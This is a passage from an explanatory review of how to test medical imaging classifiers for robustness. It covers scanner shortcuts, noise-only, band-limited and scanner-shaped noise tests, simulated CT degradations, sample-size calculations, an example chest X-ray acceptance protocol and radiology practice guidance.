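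They then corrected the visible faults in patient images from two of the devices, and a measure of how strongly the images depended on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189. Networks could still tell the devices apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Even on 3 by 3 millimetre patches, the AUC was 0.98 with several laser wavelengths and 0.74 with a single wavelength.

To test whether a diagnosis would depend on the device, they trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data. At a correlation of magnitude 0.5, about three quarters of the patients on one device would have the disease and one quarter on the other, if the groups are balanced. The network trained on such data did well on test data with the same pattern, but its AUC fell sharply when the pattern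 weakened or reversed. The AUC of a network trained without the correlation stayed stable. At the maximum correlation, networks classified every patient on one device as diseased and every patient on the other as healthy.

### The noise-only-image test

Mahmood and colleagues had already proposed a test for such shortcuts in 2021. They wanted to know whether a network for pancreatic cancer recognised the cancer or the way hospitals had made the scans. Their 82 healthy scans came from Philips and Siemens machines, and their 82 cancer scans came from GE machines in a different collection. They made noise-only images from every patient's scan:

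1. Subtract neighbouring CT slices from each other, which removes most of the anatomy.
2. Use an edge filter to find and remove the anatomy that remains.
3. Cut the result into patches of 30 by 30 pixels, and keep those whose values look like plain noise, with a single peak and little skew.
4. Average the patches for each pair of slices and enlarge the result to the network's input size.

A network trained and tested on these images had an AUC of 0.98, although it should have been about 0.5 because the images contain no pancreas. The AUC was 0.82 for a network that received only the pancreas, 0.95 for one that received the whole scan, and 0.97 for one trained on scans with the pancreas blanked out. All the networks did significantly worse on 116 patients from another collection, who were all scanned on one GE model, so the scanner's manufacturer could not indicate the diagnosis.

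The noise-only result shows that a shortcut was available, but it does not prove that the whole-scan network used it. That network did worse on noise-only images than on whole scans. Blanking out the pancreas gives more direct evidence of shortcut use, because the network performed about as well without it. However, the blanked area may still have shown the organ's shape, and the healthy and cancer scans also differed in the timing of the contrast agent. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing separately whether a model encodes a cue and whether the model relies on that cue.

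The noise-only images may have contained more than detector noise. Slice thickness differed between the collections, and that affects what remains after subtracting neighbouring slices. Averaging also leaves less noise when more patches pass the filter, so the strength of the remaining noise could reflect the patient's size. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot identify the cause. The study was also small, with 17 scans in the held-out test set. Developers can still use the test as a warning with little effort, because it needs only the development data.

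### Why added noise can miss a shortcut

An added-noise test changes the scans of diseased and healthy patients in the same way, so it leaves the link between scanner and diagnosis in place. Suppose all diseased patients were scanned on a scanner with 30 HU of noise and all healthy patients on one with 10 HU. A classifier that labels a scan "disease" whenever its noise exceeds 20 HU would be right every time without using any sign of disease.

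With 20 HU of added noise, the totals become 36.1 and 22.4 HU. Every diseased patient still has a higher score than every healthy one, so the AUC stays at 1.0 and the classifier passes. But its accuracy falls to 50% if the groups are equal in size, because all healthy patients now score above the threshold. A tester who counted changed answers would notice a serious failure, but could easily mistake it for ordinary sensitivity to noise.

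A classifier can also perform worse under noise without relying on a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used noise as an artificial shortcut by linking it to the diagnosis in the training images, then spread it equally over both classes in a test set so that relying on it no longer helped. Networks trained on clean images, which had no such shortcut to learn, also lost a significant amount of AUC on the noisy test images. A classifier that doesn't rely on a shortcut can therefore fail an added-noise test that a classifier relying on the scanner passes.

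## Tests that probe what white noise leaves out

Other tests can find many of the weaknesses that white noise misses. The cheapest need only a hospital's existing images, while the most expensive require new scans or labelled images from other hospitals. No single test detects every fault, so a hospital has to combine several, with enough patients for a pass to be informative.

### Noise in one frequency band at a time

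Adding noise in one narrow band at a time shows which frequencies disturb a classifier most. The tester needs only the test images and the classifier's answers. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a study of photograph classifiers, uses this formula:

noisy image = x + F⁻¹(F(δ) × M)

Here x is the image, δ is white Gaussian noise, and F and F⁻¹ are the Fourier transform and its inverse. M is a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen band and 0 elsewhere. The study used eleven bands, each no wider than a tenth of the frequency limit.

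Unadjusted, the formula gives some bands far more energy than others. The highest band in that study contains 19% of all waves, while the band from zero to a tenth of the limit contains 1%. To make the bands norm-matched, the tester divides each band's noise by its root-mean-square value and multiplies it by the chosen strength. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* also equalised its noise across bands.

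Results at different noise strengths are not comparable. In *The Shape of Events*, halving the noise made accuracy losses roughly a hundred times smaller. The formula for changed answers is consistent with such a steep drop. If an image's margin is two standard deviations of the score, noise changes 2.3% of answers, and halving the noise reduces this to 0.003%.

Critical band masking finds the noise strength in each frequency band at which observers get half the answers right, so testers don't have to choose a single strength. Solomon and Pelli devised it to study how people identify letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) adapted it to photographs and tested 14 people and 76 networks. The study used only about 31 images for each combination of band and strength, so a hospital copying the design would need many more for a safety decision.

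Coding errors are easy to make in band tests. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), two parts of the program stored the frequencies in different orders, so the noise labelled "low" was high-frequency and vice versa. The researchers noticed because they had measured the spectrum of the altered images. Testers should do the same before running a band test.

The band test does not cover blur, loss of contrast or scanner shortcuts. It also puts all the noise energy into one band, which real scanners rarely do, so a failure shows that the classifier is sensitive to noise in that band but does not show that patients will be affected.

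### Noise shaped to a scanner's spectrum

Noise shaped to match a scanner's is closer than white noise to what patients' images will contain. To make it, the tester measures the scanner's noise power spectrum from at least two phantom scans, multiplies each frequency component of white noise by the square root of the spectrum at that frequency, and transforms the result back into an image. Peng and colleagues used this method on their CT classifier.

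Testers without a phantom can use public data. *RIQE* (2026) describes a collection with a full-dose image and a simulated low-dose image for each of 100 patients scanned on Siemens machines. The data providers added noise to the raw readings to simulate 10% of the normal dose for the chest and 25% for the abdomen, then reconstructed both versions with the same settings. The noise should therefore be about 3.2 times as strong in the low-dose chest images as in the full-dose ones, and twice as strong for the abdomen. The chest scans also used a sharper kernel and thinner slices, so a tester cannot attribute a difference between chest and abdomen to the dose alone.

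This test shows whether a lower dose is likely to change the classifier's answers on one scanner at one setting, but not the full effect of a new kernel.

### Simulated changes to the scanner

A more elaborate test simulates the scanner. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, designed one for hospitals that have a few labelled scans and no access to the software's internals:

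1. Remove the noise from a patient's scan, and keep the removed noise for comparison.
2. Simulate the X-ray readings for the cleaned scan, add photon and electronic noise, and reconstruct an image.
3. Adjust the simulation until its noise spectrum matches that of the removed noise.
4. Reduce the number of simulated photons until the noise reaches the required strength.

They also simulated a steel rod in the spine, which causes streaks, and a patient who tilts partway through the scan. They tested segmentation networks and detectors, not classifiers, on 30 scans per task. The table shows performance on unaltered scans and the weighted average loss under each fault, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

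| Model and task | Unaltered scans | Loss under noise | Loss under metal streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, finding lung nodules | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| nnU-Net, finding lung nodules | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.264 |
| 3D U-Net, finding lung nodules | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.243 |
| nnU-Net, outlining the liver | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 3D U-Net, outlining the liver | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D U-Net with a narrow brightness range, outlining the liver | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |

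RetinaNet lost almost no performance under noise but was nearly as vulnerable to metal as the other nodule detectors. Even a test with realistic noise would not have revealed this weakness. For the liver, the three models ranked in the same order under noise as under metal. Restricting the brightness range improved the 3D U-Net on unaltered scans but made it much more sensitive to noise.

The two loss columns use different weights, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Highton and colleagues weighted each noise level by how often it occurred in their lung scans, and the mildest level works out to about 82% of the noise score. They had no frequency data for metal. Five of the six researchers work for or founded Aival, a company with a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

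They also found that detection sometimes improved when the simulated tilt fell right beside a nodule, because the break in the image marked the nodule's edge. They therefore recommend placing such faults at random.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) proposes a simpler, "physics-guided" framework that works on finished images. It adds Gaussian noise to imitate a lower dose and averages neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones. Soliman used it to test a lung-nodule detector on 21 public CT scans containing 126 nodules.

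| Condition | Nodules found (of 126) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57 | 45.2% |
| Half the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| A quarter of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The dose conditions were in effect a noise test, and the detector did almost as well in them as before. It lost four or five nodules, which could be due to chance. With 5 mm slices it missed 24 more nodules than before, and its sensitivity was lowest in this condition at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Thick slices blend a small nodule with the tissue above and below it, which lowers its contrast, whereas random noise leaves the average brightness unchanged.

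This is a clear example of a noise test missing a large failure, but the evidence is limited. The nodules came from only 21 patients. Soliman treats the scans as new to the detector, but the detector's training set, LUNA16, was drawn from the same collection, so some of the scans may have been used in training. Given that possible overlap, the starting sensitivity of 45% is surprisingly low, which suggests a problem with the set-up. In one scan, the detector found none of ten nodules under any condition.

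Both studies depend on how realistic their simulations are. A simulation can overstate one effect and understate another, as in Soliman's later kernel study. Jiu and colleagues acknowledge that they added noise to processed X-rays instead of raw detector data, and left out scattered X-rays and fixed detector patterns. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), a noise test of a head CT classifier, states that its noise settings do not correspond to any physical dose, and so avoids overclaiming.

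Realistic noise may also not always be worth the effort. Highton and colleagues cite an experiment in which lung-nodule classifiers trained on physically simulated CT noise did no better at various noise levels than those trained on Gaussian noise. That result concerns training on a single task, so it does not show which noise is better for testing.

### Real scans

Reconstructing the same raw scan with two kernels avoids simulation error and exposes the patient to no extra radiation. Scanners often keep raw data only briefly, so the hospital has to plan ahead. The tester runs the classifier on both images and counts the answers that differ. For a detector, the tester must first match the findings between the two images. Soliman paired nodules within 5 mm of each other whose sizes differed by no more than 2 mm, which leaves out any nodule missed in one of the images. The test isolates the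 effect of the kernel but cannot show the effect of a different dose or scanner.

Repeated phantom scans can cover dose and scanner too. They require scanner time and a suitable phantom, although some data are public. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* includes 100 image series from one Philips scanner alone, 20 at each of five doses. The tester repeats the scan at each setting, changes one setting at a time, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. This can find failures that a simulation would miss, such as one aneurysm detector's errors at high doses with an older reconstruction method. But a phantom represents only one patient, and it can test a classifier for missed cancers only if it contains something that looks like cancer.

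Labelled images from other hospitals are the most expensive to obtain but cover the most, including faults that nobody thought to simulate. The tester should calculate sensitivity and false alarms separately for each scanner, because a good average can hide poor results on one of them. This takes many patients, since with 50 diseased patients per scanner and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is still about 8 percentage points.

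Such data rarely show why a classifier failed, because patients, scanners and settings all differ at once. If the scanner is not recorded, spectral groups like those of Halimi and colleagues could be a rough substitute. Developers can also train a network on noise-only images, as Mahmood and colleagues did, to check whether scanner noise alone predicts the diagnosis.

### Worst-case search

A worst-case search looks for the most harmful change within a size limit instead of drawing changes at random. It needs no new images, but takes specialist skill and usually access to the network's internals. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as

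δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ that gives the largest loss

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is. A search can find errors that random noise would almost never hit, which matters for security. It does not show how likely those errors are in a hospital, and a search that finds nothing is not proof that no error exists.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of an error under realistic faults. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.68% of clean tissue images, 77% under randomly varied colour saturation, and only 40% under motion blur. They found this large weakness without a worst-case search.

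### How many images a pass requires

Suppose a band of noise changes none of the classifier's answers on 300 images from 300 different patients. If the true rate of changed answers were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, provided the images are independent. Testing three hundred noisy copies of one X-ray gives the tester a lot of information about that X-ray but almost none about other patients.

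Testing ten bands gives ten chances for such a limit to be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the tester allows each band 0.5% instead of 5%:

p = 1 − 0.005^(1/300) ≈ 1.8%

To get back to 1% in every band, the tester would need about 530 patients.

More tests also produce more false alarms. A good classifier might change its answer for only 0.1% of patients in each band. If passing a band requires no changes in 300 patients, this classifier has a 26% chance of failing any given band. If the bands behave independently, a hospital that required a pass in all ten would reject it 95% of the time.

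The remedy is to use more patients and tolerate a few changes. With ten bands, the rate is still below 2% at the following counts:

| Changed answers allowed per band | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 265 |
| 1 | 372 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 549 |

With 550 patients and three changes allowed, the same good classifier fails at least one band only about 2% of the time.

### A protocol for a chest X-ray classifier

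The protocol should start from a precise claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as one that names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. They reviewed 74 publications, drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were in agreement, and after reading the comments the researchers added a requirement on components from outside suppliers. They have not yet tried the requirements in real audits.

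For example, a hospital with three X-ray systems and a classifier that flags pleural effusion could claim that, on each system, adding noise in any one band makes the classifier miss fewer than 2% of the effusions it would otherwise flag. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own limits according to the harm a missed effusion would cause.

1. From each system, collect X-rays of 600 patients with effusion and 600 without, one per patient. Radiologists should label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
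2. Run the classifier at the hospital's own threshold. If it is right on 92% of both groups, about 550 patients in each remain for the noise tests. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity should be at least 88% on every system.
3. Measure each system's noise strength σ₀ and noise spectrum with repeated phantom exposures.
4. Generate noise at the images' original size in ten bands, and check its spectrum. Nine bands double in frequency from 1–2 to 256–512 cycles per image width. The tenth contains everything above 512, the limit for a network that takes images 1,024 pixels wide.
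5. Scale every band to a root-mean-square strength of σ₀, and then to 1.73σ₀, which doubles the total noise. Apply the pass marks at the higher strength.
6. Repeat with white noise and scanner-shaped noise of the same two strengths.
7. Use one noisy copy of each image per test, and count new misses and new false alarms.

| Noise, on each X-ray system | New misses allowed (of 550) | New false alarms allowed (of 550) | What a failure suggests |
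|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–4 and 4–8 cycles | 3 per band | 14 per band | Sensitivity to broad shading, which varies with exposure and positioning |
| 8–16, 16–32 and 32–64 cycles | 3 per band | 14 per band | Sensitivity at the scale of ribs and large vessels |
| 64–128, 128–256 and 256–512 cycles | 3 per band | 14 per band | Sensitivity to grain and fine detail |
| Above 512 cycles | 3 | 14 | Software that skips pixels when it shrinks images |
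| Scanner-shaped noise | 1 | 9 | Errors at lower doses on this system |

For the bands, these counts set upper limits of 2% on the rate of new misses and 5% on the rate of new false alarms. Each set of ten limits has its own 95% confidence. The limits for scanner-shaped noise are stricter, at 1% and 3%, because that noise could occur in patients' images. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% would still fail the test for the 1% limit about one time in nine, so a classifier that fails narrowly should be tested again with new patients.

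The correction for multiple tests covers one system at a time because the hospital can approve each system separately. A single guarantee for all 30 combinations of band and system would need more patients or looser limits. With no changes in 300 patients, for example, the limit would rise from 1.8% to 2.1%.

The white-noise test should come first, although it has no pass mark here. It takes a few minutes and can expose serious weaknesses, like those Jiu and colleagues found in chest X-ray models. If the classifier does badly, the hospital can ask the vendor for an explanation before paying for anything else. The hospital should not reject the product at once, because scanner-shaped noise may do much less harm.

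If the classifier passes with white noise but fails in one band, its sensitivity to noise varies between bands. The hospital can still use it on a system where it passes with scanner-shaped noise, but should retest it whenever the dose or image processing changes. The protocol takes about 86,000 classifications, or less than three hours at a tenth of a second each. Most of the work is collecting and labelling 3,600 X-rays, which a small hospital could share with others that use the same X-ray systems.

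The protocol covers only added noise. A complete acceptance test would also include blur, reduced contrast and common processing filters, each with its own limits. For a CT classifier, the test should vary slice thickness and reconstruction kernel too.

### Acceptance testing and monitoring

Professional guidance in the United States now supports this kind of local testing. The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) announced this guidance, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the college's usual timetable, the guidance took effect on 1 October 2026. It is voluntary and does not set a legal standard of care.

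The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* recommends that each practice test a product on its own data. For software that reads images, the data should cover a variety of scanner makers, models, protocols and image quality, and should include low-dose images and images already processed by other AI software where relevant. The practice should agree on its performance measures before testing. Medical physicists can help by checking the images that go into the software and judging how a change of hardware or protocol might affect it.

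The guidance is closest to the test on real images with results broken down by scanner. It does not prescribe a noise test, a number of patients or a pass mark. A practice that followed it might not learn which frequencies its classifier is sensitive to, but would have a good chance of noticing a scanner on which the classifier does badly.

After deployment, practices should monitor accuracy, drift and performance in subgroups, and decide who may switch the software off. The college's Assess-AI registry compares the software's outputs with labels taken from radiologists' reports, and lets each site compare its results with national figures. It already covers pleural effusion and pneumothorax.

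Soliman objects that monitoring a classifier's answers and the file headers can reveal a drop in performance but not whether a change in the images caused it. He proposes also checking the images' noise and frequency content. His evidence comes from a single nodule detector, but the check takes little effort. In the X-ray example, the hospital could repeat its phantom exposures every few months and compare the new noise spectrum with the one from acceptance testing. If the noise has clearly changed, or the vendor has updated the software, the hospital should run the tests again.
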